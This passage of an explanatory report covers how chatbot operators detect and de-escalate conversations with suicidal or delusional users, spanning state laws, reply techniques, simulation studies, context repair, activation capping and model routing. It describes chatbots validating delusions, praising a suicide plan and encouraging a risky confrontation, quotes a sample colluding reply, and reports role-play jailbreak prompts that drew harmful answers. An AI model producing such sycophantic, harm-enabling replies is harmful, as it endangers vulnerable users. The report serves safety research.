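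The scale was not designed to grade delusions or threats to other people. An operator might assess those by how certain the user has become and whether they intend to act on the belief. Someone who thinks the neighbours are spying needs a different response from someone who plans to confront them tonight.

### A ladder of responses

An operator can decide how strongly to respond by weighing the level of risk against the consequences of a false alarm. The following scale of responses is only an illustration.

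| Response | Signs that might justify it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Change of tone, with less flattery and no agreement with doubtful claims | Low mood or an implausible belief | Very small |
| Direct question about the user's safety | An ambiguous remark or a wish to be dead | Brief awkwardness |
| Referral, while withholding dangerous details | Thoughts of suicide, with or without a method | Irritation and an incomplete answer |
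| Session friction or a switch to a safer model | Risk that continues after a referral, or a chatbot that keeps making matters worse | An interrupted conversation |
| Human review and the offer of a handoff | Intent to act, or preparations | Loss of privacy |
| Contact with a relative or the emergency services | A plan the user intends to carry out soon, or an attempt under way | Exposure to family, or police at the door |

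The steps don't have to be taken in order. A user's message that they have just taken an overdose calls for the strongest response immediately. The chatbot should still give the crisis number and keep its tone steady while the operator acts.

Several factors can justify a stronger response. The danger is more pressing if the user has set a date for suicide, has access to the means or has attempted it before. The same is true if the user keeps returning to the subject after turning down help, or if earlier conversations showed similar signs of risk. If the chatbot has already encouraged the user's plan, the operator has more reason to stop it from writing the next reply.

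The operator can downgrade a case when the user explains an ambiguous remark, reaches a crisis line or has someone with them. Simply saying "I'm fine" is weaker evidence, especially a minute after the user has described a detailed plan. In that case, the operator might hold off on contacting anyone but keep watching for further signs.

Even experts will disagree about some cases. When the clinicians advising OpenAI rated whether ChatGPT's replies to sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

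### Fiction, jokes, slang and age

Someone who asks for help with a scene about an overdose may be writing a novel, and a chatbot that treated every dark story as a confession would be little help to writers. But a fictional frame doesn't guarantee that a conversation is safe, since some of the harmful spirals in the logs began as role-play.

The details of a story are more informative than the label "fiction". Two worth noticing are a character who shares the user's job and troubles, and a question from the user about whether the method would work in real life. The chatbot can continue the scene but leave the dose vague, since stories seldom need an accurate one, and ask once whether any of this is about the user.

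Jokes and slang cause both false alarms and missed warnings. "I'm dead" usually means that something was funny, and "kms", short for "kill myself", may be a complaint about homework. People also write "unalive" to get the subject of suicide past social media filters, and an old keyword list would miss it. When a joke and a disclosure look alike, a short question is an easy way to tell them apart. If the user laughs the question off, earlier messages still count as evidence.

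The same words can justify a stronger response when the user is a child, because children depend more on adults to get help for them. But the adult may be the danger, as when the parent whom the operator would notify is abusing the child. Operators also often don't know a user's age, and if they estimate it from the conversation, they will mistake some adults for children and restrict them accordingly.

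### The costs of over-reacting

Repeated false alarms can discourage disclosure in a way that a single one does not. Someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years might mention them in passing, get the same crisis number every time, and conclude that the chatbot can't discuss the subject. If they stop mentioning it, the detector loses the signal it depends on. A warning that comes too early could also lead someone with an unusual belief to stop talking about it.

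False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In the example with 1% false alarms, the detector flags 113,350 people a week. At an assumed five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 9,400 hours, or a full working week for about 236 people. People who urgently need help would have to wait while reviewers checked false alarms.

OpenAI tested whether safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse. Everyday replies were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference between them. That is reassuring for most users, but the few people whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as dangerous or suicidal could have a much worse experience without it showing in an average over everyday chats.

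### What the law requires

Several American states now require operators of companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, and New York was the first. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives 5 November 2025 as the start date for the law's reminders that the user is not talking to a human. The full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day but contains no reporting duty.

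The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to publish their protocol and refer users to crisis services. It also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", without naming any. The Columbia scale is an obvious candidate, but the law doesn't specify how to apply a method designed for interviews to chat messages.

Two laws from March 2026 go further. One of them, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), extends detection to eating disorders. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that operators may struggle to tell harmful messages about eating disorders from ordinary health questions.

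The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest to requiring responses that escalate in steps. If a user continues to express suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent after the first referral, the operator's protocol must provide "additional intervention." Clinical best practice must guide this intervention, but the law doesn't specify what the intervention should be.

California added stronger rules for children with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

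The statute is less strict than that. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that identifies a credible and imminent threat must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this would risk serious harm to the child, or it can give the child streamlined access to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. If the operator notifies the parent, it must also tell the child.

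The laws differ most in their reminders and reporting:

| Law | Start date | Regular reminders | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | All users, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | None |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Known minors, every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 |
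| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | All users, at the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | Number of crisis referrals in the previous year, on the operator's website and in its app |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Known or likely minors, every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Public report by 31 December each year |
| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 for the main child-safety rules | Children, periodically, with no fixed interval | Independent child safety audits |

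All of these reminders tell users that they are dealing with an AI. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors and limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits. An operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone. Whether reminders and time limits reduce harm depends on how people respond to interruptions.

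MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) names seven more states with such laws by mid-2026, including Idaho and Nebraska. WashU Law lists those two states' laws as taking effect on 1 July 2027. According to MultiState, Connecticut and Rhode Island also require protocols for threats of violence. The crisis protocols in New York, California, Washington and Oregon cover suicide and self-harm but don't mention delusions, so an operator could comply with them and still have no plan for a delusional spiral.

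The required reports will not show how well detection works. California, Washington and Oregon all require operators to report the number of crisis referrals. That number could rise because more users are in danger, because the chatbot has more users, or because the operator lowered its threshold. None of the states requires operators to report how many flags were false or how many people in danger the system missed.

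## De-escalating through the chatbot's replies

Once an operator has noticed a harmful conversation, the quickest thing to change is the chatbot's next reply. Much of the advice on what a chatbot should write comes from doctors and nurses, who have long used words to calm people.

### What a good reply does

A good reply usually begins by acknowledging the user's feelings. If a user writes that everyone has abandoned them, the chatbot can first say, "That sounds very lonely." Seiyad, Nimako and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies of how health workers calm aggressive patients in *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence*. Attentive listening and an empathetic tone were among the techniques that came up most often.

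Some well-meant phrases make things worse. *Effectiveness of De-Escalation in Reducing Aggression and Coercion in Acute Psychiatric Units* (Celofiga, Kores Plesnicar and colleagues, 2022) describes training that taught hospital staff not to say "calm down", play down a patient's problems, ask "why" questions, claim to know what someone is thinking or make false promises. A chatbot can make all these mistakes in text. For example, it makes a false promise if it says "I'll always be here for you" when the operator may soon retire the model.

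The reply should also avoid endorsing a false belief, but it doesn't have to argue with it. For *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* (2014), Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues recorded five psychiatrists meeting 14 patients for the first time. One of the most common approaches in the psychiatrists' 296 statements about delusions was to ask what the patient believed and on what evidence. The psychiatrists challenged the beliefs only cautiously, because a blunt challenge can make a patient defensive.

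Copying a psychiatrist's questions is risky for a chatbot. In a simulation by Shimgekar and colleagues, a user claimed that a website's moderators were targeting them. The chatbot called the claim alarming, then asked whether the user had noticed other patterns. A psychiatrist asks this to assess the patient, but after a reply like the chatbot's, the question invites the user to look for more signs of being targeted.

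If there is any hint of danger, the chatbot should ask about it plainly, for example "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" Asking did not appear to induce suicidal thoughts in the meta-analyses and reviews cited by *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, though many people fear that it will. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that talking about suicide often reduces distress, and describes a study in which 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said the subject had not distressed them. This evidence comes from people talking to clinicians and researchers, who can act on the answer.

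It is less clear how to word the question. McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2016), in *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts*, noted that clinicians had plenty of evidence on what to assess but little on how to ask or how to respond in a way that reduces distress.

Slowing the pace means using short sentences, asking one simple question at a time, and repeating things where needed. Chatbots tend to do the opposite. OpenAI published a model reply to a frightened user who thought aircraft were stealing their thoughts. Most of it is sensible, but someone in a panic may not finish reading it because it runs to more than 300 words, with section headings, a five-step grounding exercise and a list of people to contact.

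Where the user has a means of harm at hand, the reply can suggest putting some distance between them, such as giving the pills to a flatmate or walking away from the bridge. Suicidal intent can change within hours, so even a short delay may help. (A full safety plan goes further, but someone has to follow it up.)

Finally, the chatbot can encourage the user to talk to other people. OpenAI trains its models to encourage real-world relationships when a user says they prefer talking to AI. The suggestion is easier to act on if it names someone the user has already mentioned. Some users will refuse, and the chatbot then needs to offer something else.

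Not every reply needs all of these moves, and in an emergency the number to call comes first.

### Non-collusive empathy

Lakeman (2019) observes in *Advanced empathy* that empathising, in everyday speech, means seeing things from another person's perspective and feeling with them. This is a problem when the perspective is delusional. The solution in psychiatry is non-collusive empathy, which means acknowledging what the person is going through without agreeing with or reinforcing the delusion.

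Suppose a user writes: "The neighbours have put a recorder in the wall. I haven't slept for three nights. My sister thinks I'm imagining it, but I'm going round there tonight to make them admit it."

A colluding reply might be: "That must be terrifying, and I believe you. Your sister isn't the one living with it. Before you go, write down every sound you've heard so they can't deny it."

A reply that doesn't endorse the user's belief might be: "Going three nights without sleep and feeling watched in your own home sounds exhausting and frightening. Nothing you've told me shows that your neighbours are recording you, and I'm worried about tonight. Are you thinking of hurting them or yourself? Could you stay in for now and ring your sister?"

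Both replies open with sympathy. The first also confirms the user's belief, turns the user against the one person who doubts it and helps prepare the confrontation, though a quick reader might rate it the kinder of the two. The second sympathises with the fear and the lack of sleep, which are real whether or not there is a recorder.

How firmly a chatbot can deny a belief depends on whether the belief could be true. In OpenAI's example reply, the chatbot says outright that no aircraft can steal anyone's thoughts. But neighbours do sometimes spy on people, and a chatbot can't check whether a user's neighbours are spying, so it can honestly say only that the evidence doesn't show it.

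### What hospital studies show

Most of the research on verbal de-escalation concerns aggressive patients in hospitals. The most impressive result comes from a trial that Celofiga and colleagues ran in all six of Slovenia's psychiatric hospitals. They recorded aggressive incidents for five months in 2018, randomly assigned each hospital either to give its staff a 16-hour course in de-escalation or to continue its usual practice, and recorded incidents again during the same five months of 2019.

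Incidents fell from 441 to 136 in the hospitals with trained staff and rose from 481 to 486 in the others. After adjustment for the number of days patients spent in hospital, the hospitals with trained staff had a 73% lower rate of incidents than the others and an 86% lower rate of severe ones.

The remaining incidents were also milder. About three quarters of incidents in the trained hospitals were severe before the course, compared with 40% afterwards. However, the share with the most serious consequences, such as an injury or the need for a doctor, hardly changed (5.7% before and 5.9% after). These outcomes became rarer because there were fewer incidents, not because staff had become better at keeping an incident from ending badly.

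The trial has weaknesses. It randomised only six hospitals, and the staff who took the course also recorded the incidents, so they may have judged incidents more leniently afterwards. The control hospitals had more than twice the proportion of involuntary patients, who were more often aggressive, although the two groups of hospitals had almost identical incident rates before the course.

Other trials are scarce. Celofiga and colleagues describe a Cochrane review, a systematic review done to a strict common standard, that looked for randomised trials of de-escalation for aggression caused by psychosis and found none. The companion review, *De-escalation techniques for managing non-psychosis induced aggression in adults*, found one. That trial involved 306 people with dementia in French nursing homes and measured none of the outcomes the reviewers were looking for.

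Clinical guidelines recommend verbal de-escalation over restraint, but *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* reports that this recommendation rests largely on expert opinion. In the studies that Seiyad and colleagues reviewed, de-escalation training often made staff more confident, but the larger reductions in violence typically came where hospitals had also made other changes, such as to how they reported incidents. Aggressive limit-setting could make patients worse when staff didn't also offer them choices.

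Little of this evidence applies directly to chatbots. The hospital studies mostly measured violence towards staff, not suicide or conviction in a delusion. Much of the Slovenian course covered posture, eye contact, personal space and tone of voice, none of which a text chatbot has. The clinical evidence makes the techniques described above reasonable, but can't show that they work in a chatbot's replies.

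### Thirty simulated people, with and without delusions

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues tested how well chatbots make these moves. They collected 40 accounts of people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced, from news reports, court filings and medical case reports. They then used Claude Opus 4.6 to recombine details from these accounts into 30 fictional people aged 17 to 68. Ten believed they had a real relationship with the chatbot, 11 believed it was sentient or godlike, and nine believed they had a divine mission.

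A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, played each person over 16 turns. (Commercial models often dropped the role when the conversation became harmful.) Each person began with small talk, became mildly and then moderately distressed, and hinted at self-harm, suicide or violence in the last four turns. There were two versions of each person, with the same background and course of distress, but only one had the delusion. The team generated 4,200 conversations with six chatbots.

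An LLM judge scored each reply on how much it confirmed a delusion, how much it enabled harm, and whether it directed the user to professional or social support. Its safety scores agreed well with human raters' scores (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its empathy scores agreed much less well (0.31 to 0.55).

The table shows the last four turns, when the user was in danger. Harm scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

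| Model | Pointed to help: no delusion | Pointed to help: delusion | Harm score: no delusion | Harm score: delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% | 0.67 | 1.29 |

Over whole conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion or carried on without addressing it in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for the three smaller open models.

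In one of OLMo's failures, a simulated school principal announced a plan to go to a bridge and called it obedience to God, not suicide. OLMo praised the decision as rooted in faith and added that God would be there whatever came next. When the same character described suicidal thoughts without the religious delusion, OLMo suggested talking to a friend, a counsellor or a mental health professional.

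The models still recognized the distress. When asked to rate it before replying, the four open models gave the highest rating to at least 88% of the delusional users' messages in the last four turns, almost as often as without the delusion. *Lost in Delusion* calls this the recognition-intervention gap.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the gap begins earlier in the conversation, as the chatbot accepts one false premise after another. They had GPT-5.4 label 50 matched pairs of conversations for different kinds of sycophancy. After a chatbot had accepted the user's premises for at least four turns in a row, it pointed to help in only 24% of replies to delusional users in danger, compared with 60% when there was no delusion. By then, a warning would contradict much of what the chatbot had already written. The correlation may not be causal, since weaker models may both accept more premises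 and offer less help.

### Why rating distress failed and checking for delusion helped

The researchers then tried eight ways of preparing a reply with the four open models. In six of them, the model first wrote an assessment, guidance or a summary, and the software added this to the model's instructions before the model replied to the user. The first column of figures gives the average confirmation of the delusion, from 0 to 2. The other two columns again cover the last four turns.

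| What the model did before replying | Confirmed the delusion | Pointed to help: delusion | Pointed to help: no delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.88 | 36% | 47% |
| Rated the user's distress | 0.83 | 38% | 58% |
| Rated distress, then wrote guidance | 0.75 | 43% | 58% |
| Checked for delusion | 0.66 | 39% | 47% |
| Checked for delusion, then wrote guidance | 0.60 | 45% | 58% |
| Wrote guidance only | 0.88 | 34% | 46% |
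| Summarised the conversation | 0.94 | 28% | 41% |
| Read a fixed safety instruction | 0.75 | 40% | 53% |

Rating distress reduced the odds of a more harmful reply by 64% for users without delusions (an odds ratio of 0.36). When a delusion was present, the odds ratio was 2.69 times as high, at about 0.97, which means rating distress had almost no effect.

One reason is that the models already recognised the distress, so the rating added little information. Another is that the usual advice for a distressed person is to listen and validate, which can be harmful when the distress is tied to a false belief. One simulated student had not eaten for three days and wrote that only the screen was real. Llama-3.1-8B rated his distress correctly and wrote itself guidance to validate his emotions and encourage him to seek help if necessary. It then told him not to worry about physical hunger. Only 3.7%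 of the guidance that followed a distress rating in delusional conversations contained any term related to delusion.

Checking for delusion identifies what the reply must not validate, and the guidance turns this into an instruction. Together they were the only preparation that reduced confirmation significantly more in delusional conversations than in others (odds ratio for the difference 0.40, *p* = 0.011). Checking without guidance also reduced confirmation more in delusional conversations, but that difference could have been chance (odds ratio 0.68, *p* = 0.29).

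The combination also multiplied the odds that a reply pointed the user to help by 1.91. The extra gain under delusion was uncertain with the original judge (1.65, *p* = 0.098) but clear when Llama-3.3-70B judged the same replies (2.30, *p* = 0.001). Even so, only 45% of replies to delusional users in danger pointed them to help, slightly less than the share for other users with no preparation.

In one pair of conversations, a simulated woman believed that carers were poisoning her mother, and planned to take her out of the care facility. Without preparation, Qwen3-30B called the woman a "guardian of the unseen" and encouraged the plan. With the check and guidance, it urged her to talk to a mental health professional before doing anything irreversible, and added that it wasn't questioning her faith.

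The method depends on a model's ability to recognise delusions, which varied widely between models. OLMo missed 80% of delusional messages. Llama-3.1-8B caught most of them but also flagged 62% of the messages from users without delusions. One of those wrongly flagged messages came from a worried daughter who wanted to try sage and lavender oil for her mother, and the chatbot's guidance was to challenge her "delusional thinking". An operator could use a stronger model for the check, though the study didn't test this.

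The results also call for caution because the simulated users responded to each reply, so conversations with different preparations diverged and the study wasn't comparing replies to identical messages. The study left out persecutory delusions such as the one about the neighbours. It also can't show whether the method would improve the best models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no room for improvement.

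Their near-perfect scores come from simulated conversations that all started fresh and ended after 16 turns, and may not hold in harder ones. In the replay test on real users' logs, where the conversations were already going badly, Claude Haiku 4.5 discouraged self-harm in only about half of its replies.

### A delusion score at every turn

Shimgekar and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which software scored the simulated user's latest message at each turn and inserted the number into the chatbot's prompt. The score, from 0 to 1, was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the message was delusion-related. They trained the classifier on 3,000 Reddit posts, half of them from forums about experiences such as paranoia and depersonalisation. The prompt included an instruction to respond "accordingly", but no explanation of what the score meant or what a suitable response would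 be.

The score turned a rise in the simulated users' delusion-related language into a decline:

| Model | Change per turn without the score | Change per turn with the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 |

Two people judged whether such language was decreasing in 100 of the conversations, and their judgments matched the presence or absence of the score in 88% of cases. The method requires no retraining, so an operator could add it to an existing chatbot quickly.

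This looks like a better result than the one in *Lost in Delusion*, where a bare check for delusion had no clear effect, but the studies measured different things. Aquilina and colleagues scored what the chatbot wrote, while Shimgekar and colleagues scored what the simulated user wrote next, using the same classifier that supplied the number in the prompt. If the chatbot steers the conversation towards cooking, the score will fall even though the user still thinks the moderators are watching. Shimgekar and colleagues also didn't measure whether the chatbot encouraged dangerous acts or discouraged people from seeking help.

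Both studies do suggest that a model can reply more safely once something draws its attention to the delusion.

### OpenAI's compliance figures

OpenAI retrained its model instead of adding to the prompt. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers and advising on what it should do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August 2025 with the update of 3 October.

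| Area | Compliant before | Compliant after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The compliance figures come from automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each area. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so 91% compliance doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users on ChatGPT get a bad answer. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in a separate set of long conversations, where earlier models had tended to perform worse.

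The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and built the automated test. The clinicians, who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, found smaller gains. The two sets of results can't be compared directly because their baselines differ, but the clinicians' judgement is probably the more reliable measure of how much the replies improved.

A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A reply that sympathises but omits the crisis line and one that praises a suicide plan would both count as not fully compliant. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) uses a more informative rubric, which counts pushback, de-escalation, safe redirection and suggestions to seek help separately and rates the strength of each. With such scores, an operator could see, for example, that its chatbot always gives the crisis line number but never questions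 a false belief.

A chatbot's reply can meet every requirement and still leave the user just as determined to act, so compliance doesn't show how the reply affected the user.

### Warmth and firmness

The main disagreement is about how warm a chatbot should be with someone whose beliefs are false. A warm reply may keep a frightened person talking but may also strengthen the belief. A firm reply avoids strengthening the belief but may drive the person away, perhaps to a more agreeable chatbot.

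Psychiatrists disagreed about how to respond to delusions long before chatbots. According to *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, many of them learned not to engage with delusions at all, and many clinicians still fear that an empathetic response will make a delusion worse. But patients often want to discuss their beliefs and expect the clinician to listen. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* adds that how a psychiatrist first responds to a delusion may determine whether the patient accepts treatment, which is a reason to respond warmly.

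The evidence on chatbots gives more reason to worry about emotional validation. *Lost in Delusion* cites research finding that training models to be warmer made them more likely to validate false beliefs. In its own simulations, 73–81% of the replies in which the four open models validated a delusional user's emotions also endorsed a delusion, left one unchallenged, or enabled harm. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer suggestions of help, whether or not the user was delusional.

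Making a chatbot firmer also has drawbacks. Checking for delusion and writing guidance made the open models more dismissive of delusional users' emotions, raising their score from 0.49 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 was as safe as GPT-5.5 but more dismissive (0.71 against 0.38), although these scores are among the judge's least reliable. When one simulated user treated Claude as an emotional anchor, Claude called this a warning sign and explained that its apparent insight was pattern matching, but the user took the frankness as further proof that Claude was becoming conscious.

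GPT-5.5 handled a similar problem more gently. A simulated young woman who was harming herself refused to call anyone because, she said, they would only try to fix her. GPT-5.5 replied that it could understand why she felt that way without agreeing that she should go on hurting herself. It then suggested she start a call to a crisis line by saying she didn't want advice, only someone to stay with her. The reply was warm about her feelings but still firm about the self-harm, so a chatbot doesn't always have to choose between warmth and firmness.

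It is unknown whether firm replies would drive real people away. Neither study could test this, because the simulated users had to keep writing until the last turn, however cold the chatbot was. No published trial appears to have tested whether de-escalating replies reduce harm to real users once a conversation has turned dangerous. Some trials of mental health chatbots such as Woebot, a structured program that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, found short-term improvements in symptoms, but these trials tested courses of self-help, not what a general chatbot should say to someone in crisis.

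Until there is such a trial, the balance should probably depend on what would happen if the user left. If someone is alone at night with a plan to die, the chatbot may be their only contact, and keeping them talking until another person can take over is worth some risk of sounding too agreeable. A chatbot can be more direct with someone in a delusional spiral who is in no immediate danger, because leaving the conversation may be the best available outcome.

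## Changing the model or its context when replies keep going wrong

Telling a chatbot to reply better may not be enough once a conversation has gone badly wrong. If it has agreed for 200 messages that the neighbours are spying, an instruction to stop agreeing is only a small part of a context full of agreement. The operator can instead change what the model reads, restrict the model's internal activity, or have a different model write the replies.

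### Why asking for a fresh start may not work

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether models recover after a user pushes a false claim and then drops it. In each test, a scripted user insisted more and more strongly on one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, such as whether toads are frogs. Shnaidman then applied a repair, asked the question again, and compared the model's answer with the one it gave without any pressure.

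Seven open models each answered 500 questions from each of two test sets, one on common misconceptions and one on harder academic subjects, giving 14 pairs of model and test set. A pair counted as recovered only if the answers returned almost exactly to normal. For example, accuracy could be at most one percentage point lower than without the pressure.

| Repair | What the model still read | Pairs recovered |
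|---|---|---|
| The user asks it to ignore the earlier messages | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| A system instruction warns of incorrect pressure | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| The model checks its own answer | Everything | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A summary without the user's insistence | 11 of 14 |
| Factual reconstruction | A rebuilt statement of the task | 12 of 14 |
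| Truncation | The conversation without the pressure | 14 of 14 |
| Deletion | A fresh context with the question | 14 of 14 |

A repair could fail this strict test and still help. On the academic questions, the pressure raised the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the wrong answer from 8% to 97%, and a request to ignore the earlier messages lowered it to 34%. For Mistral-7B, the same request lowered it only from 92% to 75%.

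Removing only some of the pressure from the history left much of its effect in place. In five badly affected pairs, the wrong answer was still 46 percentage points more likely than normal after a reset request. Removing the most forceful turn reduced this to 41 points, and removing the moderately forceful one as well reduced it to 28. The excess disappeared only when Shnaidman removed all the pressure.

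Models could also recover with the whole conversation still in context if they received trusted evidence. This raised accuracy to 93%, compared with 37% after an ordinary reset request. But the evidence came from the test's answer key, and operators have nothing equivalent for checking claims such as a user's belief that their neighbours are spying on them.

The study measured factual answers, not replies to users in crisis. The models were small, and Shnaidman's exploratory tests with open-ended answers gave weaker results that varied more between models. The study also can't separate the effect of the user's insistence from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers. In the chat logs, a chatbot's own delusional replies had the most persistent influence on what it wrote next, so a similar problem seems likely in delusional spirals. It is unclear whether the same repairs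 would work there.

A reminder may restore a model's manner more easily than it removes a false claim. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied long coding sessions donated by programmers, in which models that normally deny having preferences began to name a favourite programming language. Compaction, in which software summarises older messages to save space, did not reliably reverse this change. A short scripted exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it an example of the expected reply reversed it in nearly all the models measured, though placebo exchanges suggested that the interruption mattered more than the wording. A chatbot might regain its professional tone this way but still treat the spying as fact.

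### Removing the false claims but keeping the warning signs

Deleting the history can also delete the user's disclosures. If a user describes a suicide plan in their 40th message and the operator removes the first 100, a later question about the height of a bridge will look harmless. The operator could avoid this by keeping a record of earlier risk, as OpenAI's safety summaries do, while removing the chatbot's agreement with false beliefs.

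For the user who planned to confront the neighbours, software could replace the old messages with a note:

"The user reports three nights without sleep and plans to confront the neighbours tonight. The user believes the neighbours are recording them. Nothing in the conversation confirms this, although the chatbot agreed with it in earlier replies. The user's sister doubts it and may be able to help."

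A separate model should probably write the note, because the chatbot that endorsed the belief might present it as fact. The note also has to replace the old messages. In *Lost in Delusion*, adding a summary while leaving the conversation in place made replies slightly worse.

The user can still scroll up and see the chatbot's earlier replies. If the chatbot suddenly denies having agreed, someone who already feels watched might conclude that the neighbours have tampered with it. The note mentions the earlier replies so that the chatbot can admit the mistake: "I agreed earlier that they were recording you. I shouldn't have, because I had no way of knowing."

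### How activation capping works

Activation capping changes the model's internal activity instead of the text it reads. As the model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable traits, such as flattery.

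Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a chatbot's activations that tracks its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three open models play 275 characters, from an editor to a ghost, and averaged the activations during each character's replies. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The resulting direction points from role-playing towards the usual assistant, and software can measure how far along it a reply lies.

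The team next tracked this position in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. A reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Models moved away from their usual character after emotional disclosures or demands that they reflect on their own nature, and returned to it after practical questions.

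Drift doesn't always cause harm. A model playing an angel is about as far from the usual assistant as one playing a demon, and much less dangerous. But replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful, so Lu and colleagues set a limit on how far the model could drift:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the assistant direction (with length 1), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If the limit is 5 and the position is 7, the formula changes nothing. If the position is 3, the software adds 2 units in the assistant direction to reach 5, without changing the rest of the activity at that layer. The team set the limit near the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied it at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B).

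### What capping achieved

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to give harmful answers. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies to 65–89% of these prompts. Capping, which the team applied only to Qwen and Llama, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which makes Claude and took part in the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its own summary. Even a 60% cut would leave many harmful replies, since a rate of 80% would fall only to 32%.

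These prompts imitate people who are trying to get harmful answers. For vulnerable users, the evidence is a few conversations that the team replayed with the same user messages and the cap switched on.

In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." With capping, Qwen's reply was more measured about AI consciousness and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, a user who had grown attached to Llama said they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, Llama recognised signs of serious distress and gently suggested contact with other people. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

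The replays applied the cap throughout, so the model's worst replies weren't in its context when the crisis came. They suggest that capping can keep a conversation from deteriorating, but they don't test whether it can improve one that already has. If an operator switched the cap on halfway through, the earlier replies would still be in the context.

A limit set in English may also be wrong for other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) found that the average position of Qwen's ordinary replies was below the English limit in each of 30 other languages. The limit would therefore alter normal conversations, most of all in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether this would make the replies worse.

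Capping also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from another developer usually doesn't have. Lu and colleagues tested it only on open models without extended reasoning, so its effect on the most capable current chatbots is unclear.

### Routing to another model

Routing software decides which model answers a message. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The company explained that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

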